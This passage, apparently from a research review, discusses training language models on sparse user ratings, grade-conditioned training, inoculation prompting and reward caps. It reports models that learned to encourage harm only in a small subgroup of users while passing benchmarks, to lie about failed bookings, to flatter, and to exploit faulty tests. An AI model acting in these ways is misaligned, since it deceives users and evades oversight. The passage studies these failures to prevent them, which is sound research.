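The researchers then changed the drugs-and-violence setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from the background information in the prompt and encouraged them, but behaved properly with everyone else. In one version the background described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on that wording. Training produces this split because a model that can tell the two groups apart can get approval from both, by behaving well with 98% of users and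 harmfully with the other 2%.

Average approval would hardly reveal this. Even if approval among the 2% rose from nothing to 100%, overall approval would rise by only two points, which would look like an improvement. The targeted model also scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests could miss a similar problem if they don't include the users the model has learned to treat differently.

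Mixing safety data into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the drugs-and-violence setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead.

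The experiment involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. But their argument needs only a small minority to give such feedback, and real ratings provide some evidence that people do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution, and in others it wrote every message for the user to send to a romantic partner.

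Distorted beliefs were the most common kind of severe case, and these cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training on these ratings would therefore tend to reward the wrong behaviour, although the researchers didn't train a model on them. Users also chose whether to give a rating, which makes the result harder to interpret.

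### Who clicks, and what silence means

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that people mostly rate answers when they are delighted or, far more often, when something has gone wrong. They cite a deployed system where only 34% of the ratings were positive, although their method estimated that 83% of answers were satisfactory. Both figures come from an earlier filing on the same method. If dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, that alone would produce the gap.

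A bias of that size ruins the average but needn't mislead training. Suppose satisfied users who click always choose thumbs up, and dissatisfied ones always choose thumbs down. For any answer,

log-odds of thumbs up among clicks = log-odds of satisfaction + ln(a/b)

where a is the chance that a satisfied user clicks and b the chance that a dissatisfied one does. If b is 9.5 times a for every answer, every score drops by the same 2.25 and the order of the answers stays the same. The damage comes when a/b differs between kinds of answer. In this invented example, a plain answer and a warm one satisfy equally many people, but the warm one makes satisfied people more inclined to click.

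| | Plain answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs up | 1% | 4% |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs down | 5% | 5% |
| Thumbs up as a share of clicks | 44% | 76% |
| Thumbs up as a share of all users | 0.8% | 3.2% |

A method that ignores silent users, such as KTO or BCO, learns from the 44% and the 76%. Meta's classifier counted silence as a zero, so it would learn from the 0.8% and the 3.2%. Both approaches favour the warm answer, although it satisfies no more users than the other one. The trained model then also responds warmly to questions where warmth may do harm, such as whether to stop taking a medicine.

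The high approval that Sharma and colleagues found has the same two possible explanations. Users may like those conversations more, or satisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating. The mix of ratings can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues point out that as a model makes fewer basic mistakes, people complain about them less, and conversations about personal troubles may make up a larger share of the ratings.

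Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct for selection by grouping conversations by topic and estimating quality and click rates in each group. They tested this on a public dataset with simulated clicks, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the clicks was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best model was off by 4 to 13 points, but only when they gave it rough prior information about how often people click. Without that information, the models they tried were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and click rates fit the same counts.

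One proposal is to take the prior information from the feedback itself, including how far thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. That ratio is ambiguous too, since many thumbs down could mean bad answers or users who are quick to complain. The method also estimates the quality of a whole system, whereas a training reward has to be accurate for individual answers.

### Using the clicks more cautiously

Meta's later work gives user reactions a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including hearts and thumbs down, but kept only two, one for thumbs up and one for whether the user would write back within ten minutes. They used these to select examples for the model to imitate, and used comparisons by trained annotators as the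 main reward. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests. Combining signals may have helped, since a needless farewell could earn a thumbs up but would give the user little reason to write back. But higher engagement doesn't show that the model avoided sycophancy, because people might spend more time with a model that flatters them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) extends the idea by predicting many behaviours over different periods, so developers can reward some and penalise others.

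A statistical correction can recover part of the information lost when labels are missing. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) teach a model to write like a particular user. They count the user's own past texts as thumbs up and other people's texts as thumbs down, rather than using real ratings. This labelling penalises some things the user does too, such as staying on topic and describing the food in a restaurant review, because other people's texts also do them.

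Their remedy treats the other texts as a mixture in which a share α resembles the user's own. Let A be the average loss when all the other texts count as thumbs down, and T the average loss when the user's own texts do. The estimated loss on the part that really differs is

(A − αT)/(1 − α)

and training uses this in place of A, or zero if it is negative. The researchers measured how many words the model's text shared with what the user had actually written. On all five writing tasks, plain KTO and BCO did worse than simply imitating the user's texts, while the corrected version did better. For reviews, the scores were 0.298 for KTO, 0.315 for BCO, 0.319 for imitation and 0.353 with the correction.

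The same formula could apply to silence, which also mixes approval with disapproval, so that satisfied users who stay silent no longer count as complaints. But it works only if the labelled approvals are typical of all approvals. Meta's hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they are weak evidence about someone who got a correct answer on tax and closed the window. Correcting for silence would also not remove the preference for farewells.

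Users sometimes supply the missing reason in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such remarks as too noisy to be a good training signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree, but they too had to discard many. A language model classified only 48% of the critical remarks as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan, they haven't found a fault in the recipe, but a thumbs down from them would still count against it.

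When a large model revised its answers using the relevant remarks, it dealt with the problem in 89% of real cases, against 70% without them. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Another language model checked the revisions, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human annotator, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. The researchers also had the models revise single answers and didn't train a model on the remarks.

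They then asked an AI judge which revision was better in the cases where, according to the same check, only the revision made with the user's remark had solved the problem. For the large model's revisions, the judge chose the one that had solved the problem only 34% of the time. Replacing users with an AI judge would avoid the question of which users click, but it could also discard corrections that only the user knew to make.

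## Can a model be told how to read a grade?

The methods covered so far use a grade as a reward or to decide whether to keep an example. Developers can also put the grade into the text that the model reads. They train the model to produce an answer of a stated grade, then ask it for an answer with a high grade. This makes failed answers useful for training, because they show the model what a low-graded answer looks like.

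### Asking for a pass

In the earlier example, a model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in quality, and those at 5 or above pass. Asking the model for a passing answer gives an average quality of 7.5 at best, the same as imitating the answers that passed. A finer scale raises the average. With five equally wide grades, asking for the top one gives an average of 9. With a hundred grades, it gives 9.95, but only one training example in a hundred has the top grade.

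The ideal model gives each answer with a probability proportional to the answer's starting probability times its chance of getting the stated grade. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is also the best policy when the reward is the logarithm of that chance and the penalty for departing from the starting model has a strength of 1. If 99% of raters would pass one answer and 95% would pass another, asking for a pass therefore barely favours the first, so a pass still works much like a target to reach.

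*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes the method for chatbots. With pass and fail labels, the developer trains the model with a 1 before each passing answer and a 0 before each failing one, then prompts it with a 1 to get a good answer. Unlike a model that imitates only the good answers, this one also learns what separates them from the bad ones. But the data must already contain some good answers, and for long tasks the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

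### From mediocre play to good play

In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) used the idea to train simulated robots. They point out that a mediocre attempt is an ideal demonstration of how to get a mediocre score. Their program picks a target score, makes an attempt, labels the attempt with the score it actually got, and trains on everything collected so far. It raises the target as better attempts come in.

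They tried two kinds of label: the total reward that followed an action, and the action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage worked much better on all four tasks. It performed about as well as or better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but worse than the best methods of the time. The network also had to be built so that it couldn't easily ignore the target. Multiplying the target into each layer worked better than adding it to the list of inputs.

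The best-known version is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It uses the same kind of network as a language model and processes a game as a sequence of situations, actions and returns, where the return is the total reward still to come. To use it, a developer sets a target return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 10, the next target is 90.

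One of their tests had a pass/fail label. An agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second and open a door in a third, and earned a reward only at the end. The training data came from agents moving at random, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these attempts, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for a success. But a model that imitated only the successful attempts did about as well, at 95.1%.

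The failures were more useful when good data was scarce. On four Atari games, Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of another agent's recorded play. In the table, 0 is the score for random play and 100 is a professional player's score.

| Game | Asking for a high return | Imitating all the data | Imitating the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Q*bert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
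| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

In the games, imitating only the best tenth of the data left too little to learn from. Asking the model for a high return worked better in every game, although it scored slightly lower than plain imitation in Q\*bert, and results varied a lot across the three Breakout runs. On the robot tasks, where data was plentiful, imitating the best tenth worked as well on average as the Decision Transformer.

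The transformer may matter less than the target return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes later work in which a small ordinary network, also given a target return, matched the transformer on most of the robot tasks.

SteerLM, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023, applies the idea to human ratings of a chatbot's answers. Raters score answers on several attributes, such as quality, humour and toxicity. One model learns to predict these scores and then scores more conversations. The language model learns to produce each answer from the prompt and the answer's scores. Next, the developers ask it for top-quality answers, score them, and train it again on those answers with the scores they actually received. Users of the finished model can ask for the top quality score and set the other attributes as they like.

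Rating attributes separately makes it clearer which property each rating tracks, so a developer can ask for high quality without also asking for length. But it doesn't make the scale for each attribute any finer. If raters give full marks to any answer that does what was asked, asking the model for full marks doesn't ask for anything better.

### Asking for more than anyone achieved

A developer can also request a higher return than any in the data. Chen and colleagues found that achieved returns rose closely with requested ones on every task they tried. On Seaquest, they could request a higher return than the best recorded game had achieved, and they took this as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues had written more cautiously that such policies might or might not generalise to higher rewards.

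The training objective doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs. For each example, the loss is −ln π(action | situation, grade), and the grade is always one that somebody received. If ratings run from 0 to 4, no term in the loss contains a 5. Models that behave identically on grades 0 to 4 therefore have the same loss, whether they answer a request for a 5 with something better than a 4, their usual 4, or nonsense. The line, the step and the hump from the first section all fit the data again, here as ways of responding to a requested grade. Rawat makes the same point about returns far above those in the data.

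*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a simple case where the request fails. It describes a game with two moves, each worth 0 or 1. The data contains two games. In one, the player earned 0 and then 1, and in the other, 1 and then 0. Both totals are 1, so a request for a total of 2 is unfamiliar to the model. If the model treats it like the nearest familiar request, it falls back on the games that totalled 1, and half of those begin with the move worth 0. The data includes the better move at each step, but never both in the same game. The proof assumes this fallback, and a real network might respond differently.

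*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) removed the best actions from a small dataset, and the Decision Transformer had trouble finding them. Models that adjusted their actions using a separate learned estimate of value could choose actions missing from the data. However, these models again depend on a learned score being accurate beyond the rated examples, with the risks described earlier.

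Asking for a high grade can also go wrong within the range of the data, if the result depends on luck. Rawat explains that asking for a high return then favours actions with a small chance of a very good result over actions with a better average. Disagreement between raters could have the same effect. Suppose a risky joke gets a 4 from 40% of raters and a 0 from the rest, while a solid answer gets a 4 from 20% and a 3 from the rest. The joke averages 1.6 and the solid answer 3.2, yet asking for a 4 doubles the joke's probability relative to the solid answer's. With pass/fail labels the conflict disappears, because the answer most likely to pass also has the highest average.

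In Rawat's own simulation, a shop had to set prices for stock that would spoil. When the recorded prices were mostly sensible, models asked for roughly the best possible return earned 96% to 97% of it, about the same as plain imitation. When the recorded prices were nearly random, imitation still earned at least 95%, but the models asked for a high return earned 86%, apparently because the data contained so few examples of such returns.

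### A target that stays within reach

Setting the target is therefore a compromise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent may imitate mediocre play if the target is too low, or face a request unlike anything in its data if the target is too high.

*Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (Ding, Che and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why high targets fail. First, a bare number carries very little information, so the network may treat each return as a separate task and carry nothing over from low returns to high ones. Second, high returns are rare. In the paper's example, a good player moves up half the time, but the data has only three high-scoring moves and none of them is up. That would happen by chance one time in eight, and the model would learn that good players never move up.

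Their second reason is that a sensible target can become impossible partway through. If a robot climbing stairs takes one bad step, it may no longer be able to reach the return it was asked for. It is then acting on a request that no example covers, and may get stuck.

To fix this, they have the model predict the returns as well. One part estimates which actions the recorded policy would take, and another estimates the return each action would lead to. At every step, the program finds the highest return that the recorded policy would reach with a probability of at least δ, for example 10%, and uses it as the target. It then favours actions likely to reach the target or more. After a bad step, the target falls to a return that is still achievable.

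For a single answer, this amounts to asking for the top tenth of what the model already produces. In the same example, with exact grades, the target is 9 and the average result is 9.5. With only pass and fail labels, the highest target is a pass.

Ding and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, the new policy is at least as good on average as the one that produced the data. They also prove that its KL divergence from that policy is at most −N ln δ, where N is the number of steps. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 2.3 for one step but 230 for a hundred, so it guarantees little over a long task.

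They compared three ways of setting the target for a simulated walking robot. An expert scores 100.

| Target | Data from early practice | Data from a middling policy | Middling and expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest return in the data | 69.4 | 77.3 | 110.2 |
| Highest return, minus rewards received | 72.2 | 78.1 | 109.6 |
| Adaptive, δ = 0.1 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 111.0 |

The adaptive target helped most when the data was poor and hardly at all when it included expert play. Lowering δ, which raises the target, kept improving results over the range they tested, though they warn that too small a value would bring the old problem back. On Breakout, their full method scored 1,239 against 294 for the Decision Transformer. On Seaquest, it scored about 7, no better than the Decision Transformer and well below some older methods. The remedy works mainly by avoiding requests the model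 can't interpret, and it doesn't make the model much better at meeting requests.

### Feedback in words

A model may extrapolate more easily from words than from numbers, because a new request can combine familiar parts. A model that has seen "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong" has some basis for interpreting "correct and fast", even if no training example received that comment. Luo and colleagues compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen one.

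A feedback-conditional policy learns to produce an answer from a question and the comment that the answer received. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B and sampled eight answers to each maths problem. When a problem had both right and wrong answers, they kept one of each and had OpenAI's GPT-5-nano comment on both. After training, they put a favourable comment before each new question.

In a second stage, the model generated answers conditioned on favourable comments. GPT-5-nano then commented on those answers, and the model trained on each answer paired with the comment it received. A bad answer therefore became an example of an answer that draws criticism. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

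| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8% |
| GRPO on GPT-5-nano's scores | 38.4% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% |

The first stage did slightly worse than simply keeping the correct answers, and the full method matched GRPO. The pattern was the same on general reasoning questions. Words and scores therefore worked equally well in this experiment.

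The model did learn what the comments meant. Luo and colleagues put different comments before the questions in MATH500, a standard set of maths problems.

| Comment placed before the question | Accuracy | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct but wordy | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

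Before training, the model scored 63.8%. Praise raised that by about 5 points and harsh criticism lowered it by about 47, so asking for worse work had a much larger effect than asking for better work. This makes sense because a model can usually do a task badly on request, but asking it to do better doesn't give it skills it lacks.

Naming a property can also make the model overdo it. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, answers got shorter, earned more such praise, and got shorter still, until training became unstable. Removing comments about length fixed this, and the answers then grew steadily longer.

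The experiment didn't test the hope about new combinations, because the comments used at test time came from the same pool as those in training. It also had no human raters. When GPT-5-nano imitated casual users ("I'm satisfied with the final result") instead of professional reviewers, accuracy fell by 2.5 points but stayed well above the untrained model's. Real users would probably be less consistent than one model imitating them.

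### Describing the evaluator

A developer can describe the judge of an answer rather than the answer itself. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training prompt with the kind of evaluation that applies. After training, they switch to a label describing a better judge than any in the training data. They hope the model has already learned something about what an ideal judge would want, and that training with several flawed judges teaches it to infer the rest from the label.

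Their first experiment, on political bias, used 3,240 pairs of prompts, each asking for opposite sides of one topic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses from four points of view, none of them neutral: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. A progressive prompt got a strong response under a progressive label and a weak one under a conservative label, and conservative prompts got the reverse.

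They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without labels, with correct labels, and with shuffled labels that no longer matched the responses. They included the shuffled labels to check whether any extra text would help. They tested with 1,350 new pairs of prompts and a new label that described an unbiased evaluator. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model had treated both sides equally well. The figures are averages over five training runs.

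| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals | Difference in hedging between sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% | 1.67 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% | 1.69 |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% | 1.31 |
| Original model, no training | 82.0% | 8.7% | not given |

Correct labels made the model more even-handed, and the shuffled version rules out the extra text as the cause. But the original model did even better when given the same unbiased instruction. Training on slanted responses without labels lowered the model's score by 32 percentage points, and correct labels prevented a little under half of that loss. The labels may have protected an ability the model already had rather than taught it a new standard from flawed examples. Sonnet wrote the training responses, and Harris and colleagues warn that Haiku may favour writing by a closely related model.

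The second experiment was about sycophancy. A user answers a one-digit addition problem, incorrectly half the time, and the model has to say whether the answer is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s.

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

Harris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nine times under each condition. During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label showed it as a percentage of the maximum, from 33% to 100%. For the test, the label was 0%.

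| Model | Wrongly agreed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column apparently counts wrong agreement as a share of all questions, because the two columns add up to about 100%. Only half the questions had wrong answers, so the original model accepted about 95% of those answers. With correct labels, the share fell to about 43%.

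That average covers nine runs. In six, the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as before. Harris and colleagues also used a label of about 17% to check progress during training, and chose which version of each model to keep based on the results. So although the training examples had no labels below 33%, one did influence which versions were tested.

The reward formula explains much of the improvement. Without a label, agreeing with a wrong answer earns s, which averages 1, and correcting the user also earns 1, so on average the reward favours neither. With a correct label, the model can learn to correct the user below about 67%, where that earns more, and to agree above it. Honesty therefore earned more in the lower half of the training range, and a label of 0% is lower still. A model could pass this test by learning to disagree with wrong sums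 when the number is low, without learning what a suggestible evaluator is.

Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small demonstrations and discuss two objections. The first is that the labels may describe the evaluation badly, and the model would then learn from the bad description. They reply that describing one's feedback accurately is easier than giving perfect feedback. The second objection, which seems more serious to me, is that a model may learn that labels refer to the particular judges used in training, and may not interpret a label for an ideal judge literally. Harris and colleagues still expect the label to have some influence, but say they are uncertain.

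### Asking for the flaw

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction that requests or excuses a flaw in the examples, which is left out after training. Harris and colleagues say their own method tries to keep a link between flawed feedback and good behaviour, while inoculation tries to cut the link between the flaw and ordinary use.

Two research teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, but still in capitals. The same team also used the method to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

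Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues studied how to prevent flaws that imperfect grading encourages. To keep a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, for instance, they trained it on cheating solutions with prompts asking for code that works only on the given tests. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and still learned most of the useful skills. Instructions that brought out the flaw more strongly before training were better at keeping the model from learning it.

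A simple calculation suggests why. When a model learns to imitate an example, the push towards a behaviour is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that behaviour. If it would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If an instruction raises that to 95%, the push falls to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn those. Statisticians call the underlying logic "explaining away". Once one cause accounts for an observation, that observation is weaker evidence for any other cause. The instruction accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

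The protection can be partial. When MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model during reinforcement learning that exploiting faulty tests was acceptable, it still learned to exploit them, but it no longer became misaligned in other ways. Developers also have to know about a flaw before they can write an instruction that asks for it, and a user who happens to write a similar instruction could presumably bring the flaw back.

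One use for coarse ratings would be to pair answers that barely passed with a request for barely adequate work, so that the model doesn't learn to treat mediocrity as its normal standard. As far as I know, nobody has tested this with human grades, and it would require knowing which answers barely passed.

### Do models work out what the rater meant?

These experiments show that models can learn different things from the same examples, depending on the text around them. In the bias experiment, the responses were identical in all three versions, and only matching labels made a difference. The developers wrote the labels, and the models needed only to learn which labels went with which behaviour, so the results don't show that models treat a grade as a message and reason about who sent it, as people seem to do with praise.

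Of these experiments, the versions without labels come closest to testing what models do by default. The model became much less even-handed after training on slanted responses from both sides of politics. If it had reasoned about its sources, it might have inferred that partisans wrote the responses and stayed neutral itself. This result comes from one small model learning by imitation, and a larger one might do better.

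Harris and colleagues cite some evidence in the other direction. When a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one, it often ends up more accurate than its teacher, even though nobody tells it which labels are wrong. It doesn't correct all the errors, however. One explanation they discuss is that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and the right answer may be a simpler pattern than the teacher's mistakes. This explanation doesn't involve any reasoning about the teacher. Learning simple patterns first would help with scattered errors but not with a consistent preference for flattery, which is also a simple pattern.

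A more direct test would be to give two copies of a model the same passes and fails, tell one that the rater was strict and the other that the rater was lenient, and measure how far each improves beyond the pass mark. A third copy, used to test the default, would get no description of the rater, only examples from which it could work out how strict the rater was.

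## Does it help to cap the reward on purpose?

In the earlier sections, a pass usually became the target because coarse labels gave no extra reward for doing better. Some developers create that effect on purpose by flattening the reward above a chosen score. They do this because a reward model tends to be least reliable where its scores are highest, so training a policy to reach those scores can mean training it on the reward model's mistakes.

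Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of reliability in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They paired answers that a policy gave during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts, and checked how often the proxy reward model picked the same winner as a gold model. When the policy's answer contained only tokens that could have come next in the reward model's training data, the two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs. When it contained any other tokens, they agreed on 58.1%, not much better than chance. Answers with such tokens became more common as training went on.

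Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found a similar limit in the scores themselves. The gap between an answer's score and a reference answer's score predicts how likely a rater is to prefer that answer to the reference. These predictions matched the verdicts of a separate AI judge fairly well up to about 80%, but above that the actual win rate suddenly fell.

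### Satisficing and quantilizers

The idea that "good enough" can be a sensible goal goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people often satisfice, meaning they accept an option that meets their standard instead of searching for the best one. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and has to stay above a threshold. Even in this very simple task, "good enough" could be defined in several ways, and the definition determined whether the learner kept trying out its options forever or did so only a limited number of times.

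A satisficer accepts anything above its threshold, including a disastrous option with a misleadingly high score. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, from 2016, reduce that risk by choosing at random. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and draws one of those according to its original probability. An action that survives the cut becomes 1/q times as likely as before. (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula that also handles ties at the cut-off.)

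Suppose one in a thousand of a model's answers is harmful but scores very high. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of answers would give a harmful one of this kind at most once in a hundred times, while a system that always picks the highest score might give one every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but optimising as hard as possible might leave only bad apples to choose from.

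The guarantee covers only rare faults. If one answer in ten flatters the user and those answers score highest, the same quantilizer will flatter every time. A quantilizer also needs a trusted distribution to start from, and *Embedded Agency* treats where such distributions come from as an open question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that optimising less is worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the useful part.

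### Two formulas for a soft cap

Flattening the reward is milder: a higher score still brings more reward, but the gain shrinks. The two best-known formulas both start from a reward model trained on comparisons. Such a model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so both formulas first subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt to remove it.

The log-sigmoid transformation comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score and r_ref the reference's. They want the policy that a developer gets by asking an ideal model for a pass, as in the last section. With a penalty strength β of 1, the reward that produces it is the logarithm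 of the chance:

reward = ln σ(r − r_ref)

Fu and colleagues' method, Preference As Reward, uses the chance itself:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

When there are several reference answers, the method averages the results. This curve was chosen because it has upper and lower limits and is steepest at zero. Training starts near zero because the policy's first answers are about as good as the reference answers.

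| Score above the reference | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Preference As Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 | −6.002 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.127 | 0.881 |
| 6 | 6 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

Raising the raw reward from 2 to 6 raises the capped reward by only about 0.12 under either formula. With β = 1, training on the raw reward favours the 6 over the 2 by a factor of 55, compared with about 1.1 for either capped reward. A developer using a capped reward could weaken the penalty until the 2 beats the 0 by as much as it does with the raw reward. The 6 would then beat the 2 by a factor of 1.6 with the log-sigmoid and 1.8 with Preference As Reward, so most of the cap's effect would remain.

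The two formulas differ for answers below the reference. Improving an answer from −6 to −5 adds almost a full point to the log-sigmoid reward but only 0.004 to Preference As Reward. The log-sigmoid therefore rewards improvement most on the worst answers, where Preference As Reward gives almost no reward for it. BCO and KTO differ in much the same way on a thumbs-up answer that has become unlikely.

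The reference answer sets the level that counts as good enough. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". If the reference is too low, the reward flattens while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the formula behaves like the raw reward.

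### Does the cap improve the policy?

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with a reward model of only 220 million parameters. At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward won more often than equally distant policies trained on the raw score. One of the two evaluators was trained on the same preference data as the reward model, so it may have shared some of its errors. The other, a larger PaLM 2 model that judged the answers directly, gave the same result.

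The capped policies also relied less on two tricks that raise the score. With the raw reward, the policy turned more of its helpful answers into lists and often answered sensitive questions by telling people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Training on the log-sigmoid reward also left fewer answers with very low scores. This kind of cap can therefore shift training towards prompts the policy still handles badly, because improving an already good answer adds less reward.

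Subtracting the reference score was essential. Applying the log-sigmoid to the raw score made results worse than no cap, and subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

Fu and colleagues compared more methods, using Gemma2-2B and PPO. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests, after a correction for length. They used other prompts to choose the best version of each policy, so the "best" version can score slightly below the final version in the table.

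| Reward | End of training | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped around a running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaled to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Without a cap, the policy collapsed completely by the end of one pass through the data, while with Preference As Reward it was still good after two. But all the policies were about equally good at their best, so a developer who stopped the uncapped run at the right moment would have lost nothing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that their method would also fail if training went on long enough. The cap gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training.

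Limiting the reward wasn't enough by itself, since the clipped reward was limited and still collapsed. That may be because its limits were set around a running average, which rises as the policy's scores rise. The log-sigmoid's poor performance is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results. It may have performed poorly because it has no lower limit, so very bad answers still produce large negative rewards.

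Large rewards matter in PPO because it trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, which is harder when rewards vary widely. When Fu and colleagues switched to GRPO, which has no critic, training on the raw score didn't collapse, and their cap helped only slightly. Some of the benefit in the table may therefore come from steadier training rather than from ignoring unreliable scores.

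GRPO can also undo a soft cap. In a group of two answers, dividing by the group's spread leaves each answer's advantage the same with or without the cap, just as it does with the choice between probability and log-odds. A hard cap, which replaces every score above a limit B with B, would avoid this when both answers score above B, because they would get the same reward.

A hard cap loses more information, though. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a hard cap reduced reward hacking but erased the reward differences among good answers, and sometimes gave worse results than no cap. Pass/fail labels have the same problem above the pass mark, and in both cases the flat reward slows learning.

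### Holding a score at a threshold

The formulas above cap the reward for each answer. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) instead limited the policy's average score. They looked for proxy points, the scores beyond which further gains on a reward model stop being useful, and trained the policy to reach those points but not go past them. In symbols, with θᵢ as the proxy point for reward model i:

minimise KL(policy, starting model), subject to average rᵢ = θᵢ

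The method is a form of automatic early stopping. Setting a cap this way requires finding a proxy point, which means measuring true quality as the score rises. Wang and colleagues count this need for the true reward as a drawback. In practice, it means paying people to judge answers from several stages of training, which is expensive but would be useful for other reasons too.

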